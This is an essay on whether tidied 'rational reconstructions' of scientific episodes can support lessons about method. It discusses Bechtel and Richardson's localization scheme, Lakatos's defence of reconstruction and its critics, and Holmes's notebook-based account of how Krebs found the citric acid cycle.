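# Historians' critiques of rational reconstructions of localization episodes

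## The case histories and the stages they illustrate

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson examine how scientists find out what goes on inside a complicated system such as a cell or a brain. They discuss a series of episodes from biochemistry, genetics and brain science, and find two strategies in many of them. Decomposition means dividing what a system does into component functions, or the system itself into component parts. Localization means assigning a function to a particular part. Together they lead to what philosophers call a mechanistic explanation, which explains a system's behaviour by what its parts do and how they interact. Such explanations are now a large topic in the philosophy of science, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* treats the book as the place where several earlier lines of thought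 about them began to come together.

Historians have also studied some of these episodes. Their work covers the laboratory notebooks of the biochemist Hans Krebs, the dispute over phrenology, and Paul Broca's 1861 work on speech, among other subjects, and their accounts often differ from the philosophers'. Most of these historians were criticizing work other than Bechtel and Richardson's, but their findings matter to anyone who takes lessons in method from the book, because an inaccurate account of a discovery can weaken a lesson drawn from it. How much it does so depends on how far the lesson relies on the account, and in this book part of the lesson relies on arithmetic instead.

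### Near-decomposability

In their opening chapter, *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, Bechtel and Richardson use chess to explain why scientists need strategies. A game of 60 moves, with about 30 legal alternatives at each, has $30^{60}$ possible paths, or roughly $10^{88}$. That is too many to check, so people use heuristics, which are shortcuts that narrow a search by assuming something about what the answer will look like. *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, an exposition of the book by the philosopher Petri Ylikoski, describes heuristics as efficient, fallible and systematically biased. The bias matters most here, because it means that a heuristic fails predictably when its built-in assumption is false.

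Decomposition and localization rest on the assumption of near-decomposability, which means that interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts. The idea comes from Herbert Simon, who studied both organizations and human problem solving. *Complex systems* (2011) reproduces his two propositions. In the short run, each part behaves approximately independently of the others, and in the long run, it depends on them only in an aggregate way. Simon's example is a formal organization. In a firm with a sales office and an accounts office, for instance, how the accounts clerks affect one another's work this morning makes no difference to what the sales staff do in that time. Over a year, accounts does affect sales, but only through something like the size of the budget, and it hardly matters which clerk calculated it.

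The independence of a system's parts is a matter of degree. The philosopher William Wimsatt suggested a parameter that compares the size of the interactions within subsystems with the size of those between them. Bechtel and Richardson read it as an estimate of how wrong a model will be if its makers assumed that the subsystems were independent.

They borrow an example from the geneticist Richard Lewontin to show how much the assumption simplifies prediction. Suppose someone wants to predict the genetic make-up of a population and follows $n$ loci (positions on the chromosomes), each with $a$ possible variants, or alleles. If the loci assort independently, she can treat each locus separately and needs $n(a-1)$ variables. If they are linked, she has to follow whole combinations and needs $a^n-1$. With six loci and two alleles at each, she needs 6 variables if the loci are independent and 63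 if they are linked. With ten alleles at each, she needs 54 or about a million. This result doesn't depend on the case histories, so even if every one in the book turned out to be false, interaction would still increase the number of variables needed to describe a system.

Simon thought that many real systems would be nearly decomposable, and explained why with a story about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins these in groups of ten until the watch is complete. The other has to put every part in place before the watch holds together. When a customer interrupts, the first watchmaker loses one subassembly and the second loses the whole watch. By the same reasoning, complex organisms should evolve more quickly if they consist of stable pieces. Wimsatt and the biologist Richard Levins replied that pieces which have come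 together can then specialize and adapt to each other, making the system less decomposable than it was at first. Bechtel and Richardson leave open whether real systems are nearly decomposable. Investigators find out only afterwards, by seeing how well a model that assumes decomposability reproduces what the system does. Case histories are therefore needed to examine when the strategy works, because the theory of heuristics does not settle this.

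### From one part to an organization

Simple localization, which Bechtel and Richardson usually call "direct localization", assigns a whole capacity to one part. Their examples include the claims that the posterior lobes of the brain are responsible for vision and that the cell nucleus is responsible for genetic control. Such a claim can be true and still explain rather little. As Ylikoski puts it, we know from a successful simple localization what produces the effect but not how, so we have to ask the original question again about the part itself.

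Scientists test such an assignment by interfering with the part. They remove, damage or poison it and look for a deficit, or they stimulate it and look for an excess. Neither result is easy to interpret. Bechtel and Richardson repeat the psychologist Richard Gregory's warning that a radio may hum when someone takes out a resistor, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the resistor was a hum-suppressor. The experimenter has learned what the rest of the system does without the part, but not yet what the part contributes when the system works normally.

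Often the tests show that the part is only one contributor. Researchers then turn to complex localization, dividing the capacity into several functions and assigning each to a different part. They commonly assume that the parts work in sequence, each passing its output to the next, because people find linear processes easiest to follow.

Sometimes that fails too. In an integrated system, the parts affect one another so strongly that their organization, as well as their separate functions, explains what the system does. Bechtel and Richardson's main example is cell metabolism. Biochemists in the early twentieth century described it as a sequence of reactions, but the discovery of coenzymes and their functions showed that these linear models were far too simple. Mitochondria, where much of a cell's respiration takes place, are another example. They descend from independent organisms, but nobody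 can now understand how one functions without considering the cell around it.

Some critics doubt that the scheme can handle this end of the range. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that systems neuroscience contains explanations that violate both decomposition and localization. *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on biochemical pathways, disputes that near-decomposability is the right notion of modularity for these pathways. These objections are to the categories, and would apply even if the book's history were entirely accurate.

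The episodes fill the seven middle chapters, and the general argument takes up the rest.

- Chapter 3: physiologists have to decide whether the control of a phenomenon lies in the environment or inside the system, and for respiration they fix on the cell.
- Chapter 4: Franz Joseph Gall assigns mental faculties to separate organs of the brain, and biochemists propose competing models of respiration within the cell.
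- Chapter 5: Pierre Flourens defends the unity of the nervous system, and the vitalists, who denied that mechanism could account for life, oppose mechanistic physiology.
- Chapter 6: researchers arrive at complex localizations under constraints from above (an analysis of the task) and from below (knowledge of the parts).
- Chapter 7: biochemists first assign fermentation to a single agent, zymase, then describe a linear series of reactions, and end with an integrated system.
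- Chapter 8: geneticists move from classical and developmental genetics to the hypothesis of one enzyme for each gene, and revise their idea of what needs explaining on the way.
- Chapter 9: the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson, modellers of cognition who work with networks of simple connected units, and students of gene regulation all describe systems in which functions do not sit neatly in separate parts.

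Bechtel used the scheme again in *Gall's legacy revisited* (Zawidzki and Bechtel 2005), this time for cognitive neuroscience. In their account, speech was first assigned to Broca's region alone, and this gave way to a division of labour when Carl Wernicke identified a second region in 1874.

### A fixed order, or choices?

Readers can easily take from Bechtel and Richardson's book a law of stages, from simple to complex to integrated. Bechtel and Richardson partly encourage this reading by comparing the growth of a theory to the growth of an embryo, in which early stages disappear but make the later ones possible. The chapters roughly follow the order of the stages, and the fermentation chapter covers all of them in a single case.

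Bechtel and Richardson's actual claims are weaker. They write that simple localization "often guides the first explanatory models, even if it seldom survives", which leaves room for research that starts somewhere else. They call decomposition and localization one strategy among many, best suited to problems where nobody yet knows what a solution would look like. The booksellers' description of *Discovering Complexity* mentions "choice-points" at which different decisions lead to divergent models, and Ylikoski notes that the book presents its advice as flow charts, which appear in the chapters on complex localization, fermentation and genetics. I think their account is better read as a branching set of choices, with one route that they regard as common.

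A historian could damage the book's account by showing that the scientists in its own cases did not take the common route, or that nobody at a supposed choice point was choosing between the options it describes. Finding a field that began with a complex model would be less damaging and would not refute the account.

Ylikoski also makes explicit the scheme's advice that researchers should start with a simple hypothesis because its failure is easier to learn from. A complex hypothesis can fail in so many ways that it is hard to tell which has occurred. The advice sounds sensible, but the evidence that it works consists largely of episodes in which a simple localization failed and someone learned from the failure.

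### What the histories have to get right

The same booksellers' description calls the book's account of discovery "psychologically and historically realistic". In the opening chapter, Bechtel and Richardson ask instead for standards of rationality that are "psychologically and developmentally realistic", since it is pointless to prescribe what scientists cannot do. They are arguing against the logical positivists, who hoped for a logic of how evidence supports theories and left the finding of theories to psychology. Bechtel and Richardson reply that reasoning of a describable kind guides both, and that they are looking for the strategies that "drive scientific change", which is a claim about causes. To critics who had mocked philosophers for a "retreat to history", they answer that they are embracing history, not retreating to it. The later literature continues this approach. For example,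 *Decomposing, Recomposing, and Situating Circadian Mechanisms*, on research into daily biological rhythms, presents case studies of scientific inquiry as something the new philosophy of mechanisms required.

Given these aims, historical accuracy is a fair test, but only within limits, because Bechtel and Richardson say what they leave out. Their model is an idealization that largely ignores individual eccentricities and social circumstances. They grant that Galileo's skill at grinding lenses affected the fate of his theory, and that the French wine industry gave Pasteur opportunities that shaped his research. They have therefore already conceded that the book covers little politics or religion, and a critic needs to show that the missing circumstances change the part of the story they kept.

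Bechtel and Richardson propose to use the heuristic of decomposition and localization as a null hypothesis. They would work out what scientists would do if this heuristic were the main influence on them, then look for departures, which point to other influences. Their model is the philosopher Miriam Solomon's study of continental drift. Psychologists had already shown by experiment that people give too much weight to vivid, first-hand evidence, and Solomon used that finding to explain why geologists with personal experience of the southern hemisphere accepted drift more readily. Bechtel and Richardson admit that decomposition and localization lack this kind of experimental support, so their argument depends more on their histories. Tidied histories are poorly suited to this method because tidying removes the departures that the method is supposed to detect.

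A rational reconstruction is a history rewritten to display the reasoning that justifies a result, with whatever does not fit left out or corrected. The philosopher Imre Lakatos openly defended the practice. The term also has an older sense, the logical empiricists' restatement of scientific knowledge as axioms and consequences. McCauley (1993), in *Cross-scientific study and the complexity of psychology*, lists Bechtel among the philosophers who had moved on from reconstruction in this older sense. A philosopher can give up axioms and still tidy a history, so McCauley's remark does not settle whether the episodes in *Discovering Complexity* are reconstructions in the first sense.

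A history can be wrong in several ways, and they do not all do the same harm. Suppose an account in which biochemists assign a process to one enzyme, find that the assignment fails, and turn to a chain of reactions. (What follows is invented, and makes no claim about what happened with fermentation.)

If another laboratory had worked with chains of reactions from the start and the account left it out, the fault would be omission. The account could still be true of the people it describes, but readers would have less reason to think that their route was the normal one.

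If the chronology is wrong, the chain of reactions had already been proposed before the single-enzyme model failed. This is worse for the lesson, since a failure cannot have prompted a proposal that came before it. Both models might be real and important, but the historian or philosopher might still have added the step from one to the other.

Attributing a change to the wrong reasons is the hardest error to catch, because every date and result can be correct. The biochemists did drop the single enzyme and then take up the chain, but because a new technique had made the intermediate products easy to isolate. The failure of the localization had little to do with it. A published paper may not reveal this, since its authors have an interest in presenting an orderly argument, but notebooks and letters sometimes do.

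Bechtel and Richardson say they want to know which strategies scientists adopted and "what reasons there were" for adopting them. The phrase can mean the reasons scientists acted on at the time, or the good reasons that were available whether or not anyone acted on them. On the second reading, wrong attribution matters little, because a strategy might be sound advice even if no scientist in the story consciously followed it. But then the histories no longer support the claim that these strategies drive scientific change, and the advice needs other evidence that it works.

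## The defence of rational reconstruction

Imre Lakatos thought that philosophers should look for the good reasons behind a change in science, whether or not any scientist had acted on them. He argued for this in *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1970). The paper annoyed historians so much that its remark about footnotes is now better known than its argument.

### Lakatos's argument

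Nanay (2017) explains in *Internal History versus External History* that every historian has to be selective, because a bare series of events does not show which of them were important or which explain others. A historian of science therefore needs a principle for choosing, which Lakatos thought should come from a theory of scientific rationality. He called such a theory a methodology, by which he meant a set of standards for when scientists ought to accept a theory and when they ought to give it up.

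Lakatos discussed several kinds of rational reconstruction. Inductivists hold that scientists should accept only what the facts prove, or what they can safely generalize from them. This fits Kepler, who concluded from Tycho Brahe's very precise observations that planets move in ellipses. Conventionalists hold that theories are systems for classifying facts and that a simpler system counts as progress, which Lakatos thought fitted the Copernican revolution. But inductivists cannot explain why scientists collected certain facts and not others, and conventionalists cannot explain why anyone backed a system before its advantages were clear.

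Lakatos used "internal history" for whatever a methodology can explain as rational. He called the rest, such as personal beliefs, motives and institutions, "external history", and was happy to leave it to psychologists and sociologists. Historians normally use "internal" for the development of science itself and "external" for its relations with society. In Lakatos's usage the boundary depends on the methodology, so the same decision can be internal history for one philosopher and external for another.

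This gives him a way to compare methodologies. Karl Popper's falsificationism, at least in its simple form, requires scientists to reject a theory that makes false predictions. In 1859 astronomers discovered that Mercury's closest point to the sun was shifting in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. Newtonians kept the theory for another 56 years, until Einstein offered a better one. A falsificationist has to call them dogmatic and look for an external explanation. Lakatos himself appraises research programmes, which are series of theories that share a protected core of assumptions. Under his methodology, scientists may live with anomalies while their programme still predicts new facts. By this standard the Newtonians were rational, so their decision belongs to internal rather than external history.

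In *Beyond footnotes*, the philosopher Samuel Schindler regards what he calls the "maximization of rational facts" as the most promising part of Lakatos's view. If one methodology makes $x$ historical facts rational and another makes $y$ rational, and $y > x$, we should prefer the second. Lakatos had also considered testing methodologies against the judgements of leading scientists, but he abandoned that test partly because his own methodology would have failed it too. Counting rational facts also requires weighting them, since some matter more than others, and Schindler doesn't expect an algorithm that would settle every dispute. Lakatos didn't expect any methodology to make the whole historical record rational either. At its strongest, his defence is that a selective historian should state her principle of selection and give it up for one that leaves less unexplained.

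### The footnotes

Lakatos also suggested that, where the facts do not fit, one could tell the internal history in the text and "indicate in the footnotes how actual history 'misbehaved'". He added that internal history may sometimes be a "radically improved version" of the facts, which goes well beyond selecting among them.

Lakatos's treatment of William Prout shows what he had in mind. Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every element is a multiple of hydrogen's. The weight of chlorine is about 35.5, and in Lakatos's text Prout knows this but still believes that the true figure must be 36. Lakatos acknowledged in a footnote that Prout never knew about the 35.5 and simply thought the weight was 36. Lakatos also made electron spin part of Niels Bohr's research programme, although according to Schindler, Bohr never considered the idea. The physicist and historian Gerald Holton protested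 that this was "an ahistorical parody that makes one's hair stand on end".

Lakatos later called the remark about footnotes an unsuccessful joke and said he had never written history that way, but the Prout footnote suggests he had. Nanay (2010), in *Rational Reconstruction Reconsidered*, also notes that Lakatos had already confessed to the practice in one of the paper's notes, and finds it hard to decide whether the retraction was genuine or an excuse after the fact.

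Schindler considers both distortions minor. He seems right about Bohr, since a programme can carry a man's name without every idea in it being his. The distortion about Prout is harder to excuse, because Lakatos needed an example of someone holding on to a theory against contrary evidence, and a chemist who believes that the figure is 36 has no contrary evidence to resist. Lakatos could have replied that he was writing about the hypothesis, not about Prout's mind. In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, he places the growth of science in a "world of ideas" that does not depend on who knows them, and says that its reflection in a scientist's mind is usually "a caricature of the original". On that view, 35.5 was a problem for the hypothesis whatever Prout thought. But then Lakatos had no need to say anything false about Prout. He could have written that the hypothesis survived an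 anomaly its author did not know about, and Schindler agrees that putting the facts in the main text would have helped Lakatos's point.

### Kuhn's charge of circularity

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher whose *Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) had done much to start the debate, was as hostile as Holton. He called Lakatos's history "not history at all but philosophy fabricating examples". He said that historians leave out reports they know to be false, and would be too sensitive to the offence to include one and then correct it in a footnote.

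He also thought that the proposed test was circular. Lakatos wanted to judge a methodology by the history that people write with its help. If the methodology also lets them improve the facts, they can turn any awkward decision into a rational one, and every methodology can pass perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* records that historians and philosophical critics rejected the test as unfair for much the same reason.

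Schindler's solution is to ban the improvements. If a methodology only guides a historian towards certain facts and never alters them, the count is a real test, because the methodology can fail it. In 1980 Kuhn raised the further worry that the facts in a historical narrative already involve a good deal of interpretation, so supporters of rival methodologies may not agree on what they are counting. He still conceded that better narratives often give a central role to a larger body of evidence, though he wanted historians to write them.

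Historical evidence does sometimes correct a philosopher's reconstruction. Stathis Psillos argued in 1999 that the scientists who explained heat by a fluid called caloric had not relied on its being a real substance when they derived new predictions. This suited his view that successful theories get the important things right. Hasok Chang and Kyle Stanford re-examined the history and argued that the caloric theorists had relied on it, and Schindler reports that philosophers now widely accept the correction. The example supports Schindler's optimism, but it also shows that such corrections depend on someone rechecking the history.

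Even when the historical facts are reported accurately, counting how many of them each account can explain as rational supports Lakatos less than he hoped. He accused Kuhn of making scientific revolutions a matter of mob psychology, and presented his own account as the rational alternative. Schindler compares the two by Lakatos's own standard. Kuhn also gave reasons for scientists to tolerate anomalies. They would get little work done if they stopped for every one, and they would have to reject every theory, since every theory conflicts with some of the data. The Newtonians were therefore rational on Kuhn's account as well, and Schindler finds no historical fact that Lakatos can explain as rational and Kuhn cannot.

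Lakatos has no firm rule for abandoning a programme, either. The Copernican programme was, by his criteria, degenerating for a hundred years before Galileo and Newton rescued it, and he allowed that scientists may rationally stay with a degenerating programme if they know the risk. His test counts against simple falsificationism but does not favour his account over that of his main rival.

### Reconstruction as a first step

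Nanay reads Lakatos more charitably, taking rational reconstruction to be only the first stage of writing history. In the next stage, the historian compares the reconstruction with what happened and uses each to criticize the other. But as the philosopher Larry Laudan complained, Lakatos never explained why historians need the first stage. Nanay tries to supply a reason.

Nanay's reason is that explanations are contrastive. To explain why someone did something is to explain why she did it rather than something else, so the historian needs an alternative to compare it with. Nanay thinks this alternative comes from the reconstruction.

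His example is Charles Darwin's reaction to an objection that the engineer Fleeming Jenkin published in 1867. Jenkin assumed, as many people then did, that offspring are a blend of their parents. Suppose an animal is born with a useful variation, and it and its descendants all mate with ordinary partners. Blending halves the variation each time, so only $1/2^n$ of it remains after $n$ generations, less than a thousandth after ten. Natural selection would then have almost no variation to act on. Darwin wrote in 1869 that Jenkin had given him a lot of trouble but had been more useful to him than any other critic.

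Darwin took Jenkin's objection very seriously. On the standard account, it was a good objection because Darwin had a mistaken theory of inheritance, and the historian has to explain why he held that theory and not a better one. The biologist Ernst Mayr thought that the objection was confused. He took the centre of Darwin's theory to be the idea that individual differences are real and types are only statistical abstractions, whereas Jenkin treated variation as something that happens within a fixed type. If Mayr is right, Darwin could have dismissed the objection, and the historian has to explain why he didn't. Darwin's changes to later editions of *The Origin of Species* look important on the standard account and insignificant on Mayr's.

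This is a good argument that historians cannot avoid judging the ideas they write about. But Laudan had objected to deliberately warping the record, which Nanay's example doesn't justify. Both accounts of Darwin require a view about what was central to his theory, but neither requires a false statement about what he wrote or believed.

Nanay also drops Lakatos's separate world of ideas. In his view, Darwin's reconstructed theory is more than a list of Darwin's beliefs but still depends on them, much as a desk's shape depends on its particles even though we can describe the shape without mentioning them. It seems to follow that evidence about what a scientist thought can show a reconstruction to be wrong. If so, a historian who cites a scientist's notebooks has a stronger case against Nanay's kind of reconstruction than against Lakatos's.

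### Bechtel and Richardson are not Lakatos

The choice points in *Discovering Complexity* can supply contrasts of the kind Nanay describes. For example, a philosopher might ask why researchers divided a capacity among several parts rather than looking for another single part responsible for all of it. Both options come from the theory of decomposition and localization, and the question is useful only if the researchers were aware of some version of both.

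In other respects Bechtel and Richardson have less to defend than Lakatos, who wanted to show that as many decisions as possible were rational. They describe heuristics as fallible as well as useful, so they can put a failed localization in the main text as evidence of how the heuristic works. They can also include Flourens's opposition to localization without having to show that either he or Gall was right.

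But Bechtel and Richardson are also more open to historians' criticism than Lakatos was, because they write about discovery. Lakatos wanted philosophers to appraise finished theories and, like Popper, left their discovery to psychology and sociology. He would have classed much of *Discovering Complexity* as external history. He could set aside what Prout believed because he was not trying to explain anyone's beliefs. Bechtel and Richardson want their account to be realistic about how people searched for explanations, so evidence of what a scientist believed can count against it.

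### How reconstructions get passed on

A philosopher can produce a rational reconstruction without changing anything, because the scientists may have tidied the story first. Lindley Darden and Thomas Nickles, who both reviewed *Discovering Complexity* for *Biology and Philosophy*, had already written about viewing history in light of later results. Darden used the phrase "compiled hindsight" for the history of science in the title of a 1987 article. Nickles argued in "Good Science as Bad History" (1992) that scientists rewrite the route to a result as they improve it.

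An imaginary case illustrates Nickles's point. A chemist reaches a result through a lucky accident and two bad arguments, then finds an experiment that establishes it properly and publishes that. Her colleagues find a shorter derivation and teach it to their students. Each revision makes the result more secure and the account of its discovery less accurate, though nobody has done anything wrong. Kuhn had made a related complaint at the start of *Structure*, where he wrote that textbooks give no better an idea of research than a tourist brochure gives of a national culture. If scientists routinely revise in this way, a philosopher who works from their papers, reviews and textbooks will find, in the scientists' own words, reasoning more orderly than the reasoning that led to the discovery.

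Philosophers also inherit reconstructions from one another. A good example is Scorzato's *The oxidative phosophorylation controversy in the light of epistemic complexity*, which concerns a dispute about how cells use the energy from respiration to make ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. E. C. Slater proposed in 1953 that a chemical intermediate, known as X, stores the energy first. Peter Mitchell proposed in 1961 that there is no X and that respiratory enzymes instead pump protons across a membrane, creating a difference between the two sides that powers ATP production. Mitchell's theory had prevailed by the mid-1970s.

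Scorzato wants to show that biochemists chose the theory that needed the shortest set of assumptions. He defines the complexity of a model $M$ as

$$C(M) = \min_{M' \equiv M} \text{length}[P(M')],$$

where $P(M')$ is a written list of all the assumptions in one formulation of the model, and the minimum is over every formulation that is logically and empirically equivalent to $M$. Nobody can calculate this exactly, so he gives each assumption a rough size, as with T-shirts. In 1961 Slater needed one small assumption and Mitchell a medium one. By the end of the decade Mitchell had added one small assumption. Slater's side had added a medium one to cover chloroplasts, three small ones to explain away Mitchell's experiments, and a growing number to explain why nobody could find X.

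Then in 1974 Efraim Racker and Walther Stoeckenius made ATP in artificial vesicles (small membrane-bound sacs) using a light-driven proton pump from bacteria and no respiratory enzymes. To defend X, its supporters would have had to accept Mitchell's mechanism and also explain why it does nothing important in real mitochondria.

Scorzato takes the history from a chapter by another philosopher, Marcel Weber, and praises the chapter because it "highlights the logical steps that are philosophically relevant". That makes it a convenient source but a poor test, because a theory about logical reasons will naturally do well on a history already selected for its logical steps. Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay, who studied the rhetoric of the scientists involved, would find little in it to work with. Relying on such a history repeats the circularity Kuhn objected to, although here nobody has put a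 false statement in the text and a true one in the footnotes.

The summary may also have the order of events wrong. In 1966 André Jagendorf and Ernest Uribe reported that chloroplasts can make ATP in the dark if an experimenter creates the proton difference artificially. Scorzato writes that this triggered more experiments by Mitchell's group and lists four, but for three of them he cites papers that Mitchell and Jennifer Moyle had published in 1965. Jagendorf may have had his result before he published it, and Scorzato's tables date it to 1965, but Scorzato cites nothing to show that it prompted Mitchell's work.

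The mistake, if it is one, hardly matters for Scorzato's purpose, because he is adding up assumptions at the end of the decade and the total does not depend on which experiment came first. It would matter a great deal to someone who used the summary to learn what leads researchers from one experiment to the next.

Some of Scorzato's facts are better supported than this. He reports that biochemists claimed to have isolated X at least seventeen times between 1956 and 1972, a figure he takes from Douglas Allchin, whose interpretation he rejects. Allchin holds that the dispute had no outright winner, because the original models split into several, each with its own range of application. Scorzato asks who was still using Slater's model after 1974. The two can agree on the figure while disagreeing about the outcome, and Schindler's defence needs this kind of agreement.

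Scorzato also reproduces a table, published by Slater in 1971, that lists eight difficulties for each hypothesis side by side. The table is good evidence that Slater, one of Mitchell's main opponents, compared the difficulties of the two theories, but it does not show that he or anyone else compared the length of the theories' assumptions. Scorzato thinks the biochemists applied this standard without being aware of it.

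## Holmes and the laboratory notebooks of Hans Krebs

The biochemist Hans Krebs discovered the citric acid cycle in 1937. The historian Frederic Lawrence Holmes used Krebs's laboratory notebooks to follow the work from one experiment to the next, and published the full story in two volumes in 1991 and 1993. *Der historische Ursprung des Krebs-Cyclus* (Holmes 1998), the German text of a 1997 lecture, retells the part about the cycle. Krebs's route to the cycle is a good case for testing Bechtel and Richardson's scheme because their main example of an integrated system is the chemistry of the cell, though Holmes was not writing against them.

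### Two cycles

Cells get energy from food by oxidizing it in many small steps. Biochemists call the substances that form along the way intermediates, and the whole series of reactions a pathway. In the citric acid cycle, a two-carbon fragment of food joins a four-carbon acid called oxaloacetate to make citric acid, which has six carbons. The following steps release two carbons as carbon dioxide and turn the rest back into oxaloacetate. This can combine with another fragment, so a small amount of oxaloacetate can process a large amount of food.

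Krebs had already found one cycle in 1932, with his assistant Kurt Henseleit. The liver turns ammonia, which is toxic, into urea, which the body can excrete. HyperPhysics' *The Urea Cycle* describes the amino acid ornithine as a "carrier" that collects the ammonia. There are three reactions:

$$\text{ornithine} + \text{ammonia} + \text{CO}_2 \rightarrow \text{citrulline} + \text{water}$$

$$\text{citrulline} + \text{ammonia} \rightarrow \text{arginine} + \text{water}$$

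$$\text{arginine} + \text{water} \rightarrow \text{ornithine} + \text{urea}$$

Ornithine goes in at the start and comes out at the end, which now looks like an obvious cycle. Holmes points out that Krebs first published it as two ordinary reactions in a row (citrulline came a little later), with no circular diagram, so readers had to notice for themselves that a product of the second reaction was also a reactant in the first. Krebs called the process a *Kreislauf*, or circulation, a word he borrowed from Otto Meyerhof's work on lactic acid, and English-speaking biochemists translated it as "cycle". Holmes thinks this is why Krebs never believed he had found a new general concept.

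### What notebooks can show

Few historians have had material as good as Holmes had on Krebs. Krebs disliked throwing anything away, and when he left Germany in 1933 he took his notebooks, along with sixteen wooden boxes and several suitcases of apparatus. The National Archives' *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Sir Hans Adolf Krebs, FRS* describes a collection that fills 257 boxes. Holmes had complete notebooks for the years that led to the citric acid cycle, letters and records of lectures, and he taped conversations with Krebs in 1976 and 1977.

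Holmes reconstructs what he calls an investigative pathway, the day-by-day course of a scientist's research as the records show it. A published paper usually leaves out the experiments that led nowhere, even before the kind of rewriting that Nickles described. A notebook records those experiments with their dates. A historian can use it to find out when Krebs first tested a substance, how soon he gave up on it, and whether an experiment came before or after the idea it later supported.

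Notebooks are less informative about a scientist's ideas than about his experiments. Holmes's most important finding is that Krebs designed no experiments to look for a cycle until a few weeks before he found it. The notebooks are complete, so they are strong evidence for this, but Krebs could have considered a cycle earlier without testing for one. Holmes therefore also looked at what Krebs said in lectures at the time and asked him about it, though Krebs was remembering events from forty years earlier.

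Krebs also shaped the archive himself. The success of his urea work had made him aware of the value of his research, and he later added notes to his scrapbooks linking their contents to events in his life. Such notes can influence a biographer, but they do not change when an experiment was done.

### From February 1933 to June 1937

Biochemists had a cyclic scheme for the oxidation of food well before Krebs worked on the problem. Between 1914 and 1920, the Swedish biochemist Torsten Thunberg developed a test for possible intermediates. He added a substance to tissue extract together with methylene blue, a dye that can take up hydrogen. If the dye took up hydrogen from the substance, Thunberg inferred that the tissue could oxidize the substance, because Heinrich Wieland had argued that oxidation in living things consists of removing hydrogen. Acetic acid was a puzzle because its composition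 didn't seem to allow it to lose two hydrogen atoms, as Wieland's theory required. Thunberg suggested that two molecules of acetic acid lose one hydrogen atom each and join to form succinic acid.

In the early 1920s Wieland, Franz Knoop and Thunberg's student Gunnar Ahlgren each used this idea to propose a closed circuit of reactions. The circuits differed in detail, but in outline succinic acid turns into oxaloacetate, then pyruvic acid, then acetic acid, and two molecules of acetic acid combine to form succinic acid again. By 1930 researchers had evidence for every step except the last.

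Krebs had learned from Otto Warburg how to measure the respiration of thin tissue slices quickly and accurately, but he had not studied enough organic chemistry to work out how a series of reactions might go. He therefore took ideas from the literature and tested them without worrying much about how likely they were. This approach had taken him from routine tests to the urea cycle in nine months.

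In February 1933, at Freiburg, Krebs began to look for the intermediates in the oxidation of food. He first tested whether the substances in the Thunberg-Knoop-Wieland scheme increased the respiration of tissue or gave the expected products. He went on to a recent Dutch theory about fatty acids, then to butyric acid, then to acetic and pyruvic acids, and got nothing decisive from any of them. In April he lost his laboratory under the new Nazi civil service law. He resumed the work in Cambridge in June and spent some of that summer on citric acid. Biochemists had long known that citric acid stimulates respiration, but could see no simple chemical route from it to the other intermediates. Krebs thought of several routes, but his experiments confirmed none of them. By December he was stuck, and he went back to amino acids for two years.

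When he returned to the problem in early 1936, he had a different pattern in mind. In a dismutation, two molecules react so that one becomes oxidized and the other reduced. The newly described pathway for glycolysis, the breakdown of sugar without oxygen, contained two such reactions. While testing an old idea about amino acids in February, Krebs came across a dismutation in liver tissue, and over the next four months he found evidence for several more. Two of them were:

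$$2\,\text{pyruvic acid} + \text{water} \rightarrow \text{lactic acid} + \text{acetic acid} + \text{CO}_2$$

$$2\,\text{acetic acid} + \text{pyruvic acid} \rightarrow \text{succinic acid} + \text{lactic acid}$$

In the first reaction, one molecule of pyruvic acid becomes acetic acid and carbon dioxide while another takes up hydrogen and becomes lactic acid. In the second, two molecules of acetic acid give hydrogen to pyruvic acid and join together. The two reactions lead in a straight line from pyruvic acid to succinic acid. In July 1936 Krebs published a letter in *Nature* that presented three dismutations as early steps in the breakdown of carbohydrates, one well supported and two tentative. Holmes stresses that the new feature, as Krebs described it, was this linear series and not a cycle.

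The second reaction joins two molecules of acetic acid into succinic acid, the step missing from Thunberg's old cyclic scheme. Krebs had tentative evidence for this step, and others had evidence for the rest. He could have announced that he had completed the cycle, although this would have been a mistake, since the cell does not do it that way. He did write that earlier researchers had discussed the formation of succinic acid from pyruvic acid, but he was interested in the dismutations.

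Over the autumn the scheme became less clear. Many of Krebs's measurements allowed more than one interpretation. He found that tissue could make citric acid from pyruvic acid and a four-carbon acid, but too slowly to be part of the main route, so he treated it as a side reaction. He did not know how the citric acid broke down. Holmes found no mention of a metabolic cycle in any surviving record of Krebs's discussions of the scheme that autumn. By the spring of 1937 Krebs had stopped trying to fit his reactions into one scheme, and claimed only that they seemed to play some part in the oxidation of food.

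In the third week of April, Krebs read a short paper by Carl Martius and Franz Knoop, the same Knoop who had proposed a version of the cycle fourteen years earlier. They had worked out that citric acid breaks down through several intermediates to α-ketoglutaric acid, which biochemists could already connect to succinic acid and so to oxaloacetate. Krebs knew from his own experiments that tissue could make citric acid from substances in that group, so his side reaction was one half of a loop.

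Within days Krebs and his research assistant, William Arthur Johnson, confirmed the breakdown in pigeon breast muscle, using inhibitors that stopped the process at the expected intermediates. On 4 June Johnson found that tissue without oxygen makes citric acid from oxaloacetate alone, and faster than from oxaloacetate and pyruvic acid together. Krebs therefore gave up the idea that a dismutation was responsible. Oxaloacetate supplies only four of citric acid's six carbons, and Krebs called the source of the other two "triose" without identifying it.

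Three days later Johnson added a little citric acid to tissue and measured how much extra oxygen the tissue used. To oxidize citric acid completely takes a fixed amount of oxygen:

$$\text{C}_6\text{H}_8\text{O}_7 + 4\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{O}_2 \rightarrow 6\,\text{CO}_2 + 4\,\text{H}_2\text{O}$$

The tissue used more than twice that amount. There was too little citric acid for it to be only fuel, so it had to be helping the tissue oxidize something else, as it would if the tissue kept remaking it. Krebs now thought the evidence was good enough and quickly wrote a short paper for *Nature*. Borrell recounts in *Nature rejects Krebs's paper, 1937* that the journal turned it down. Krebs and Johnson published in *Enzymologia* the same year.

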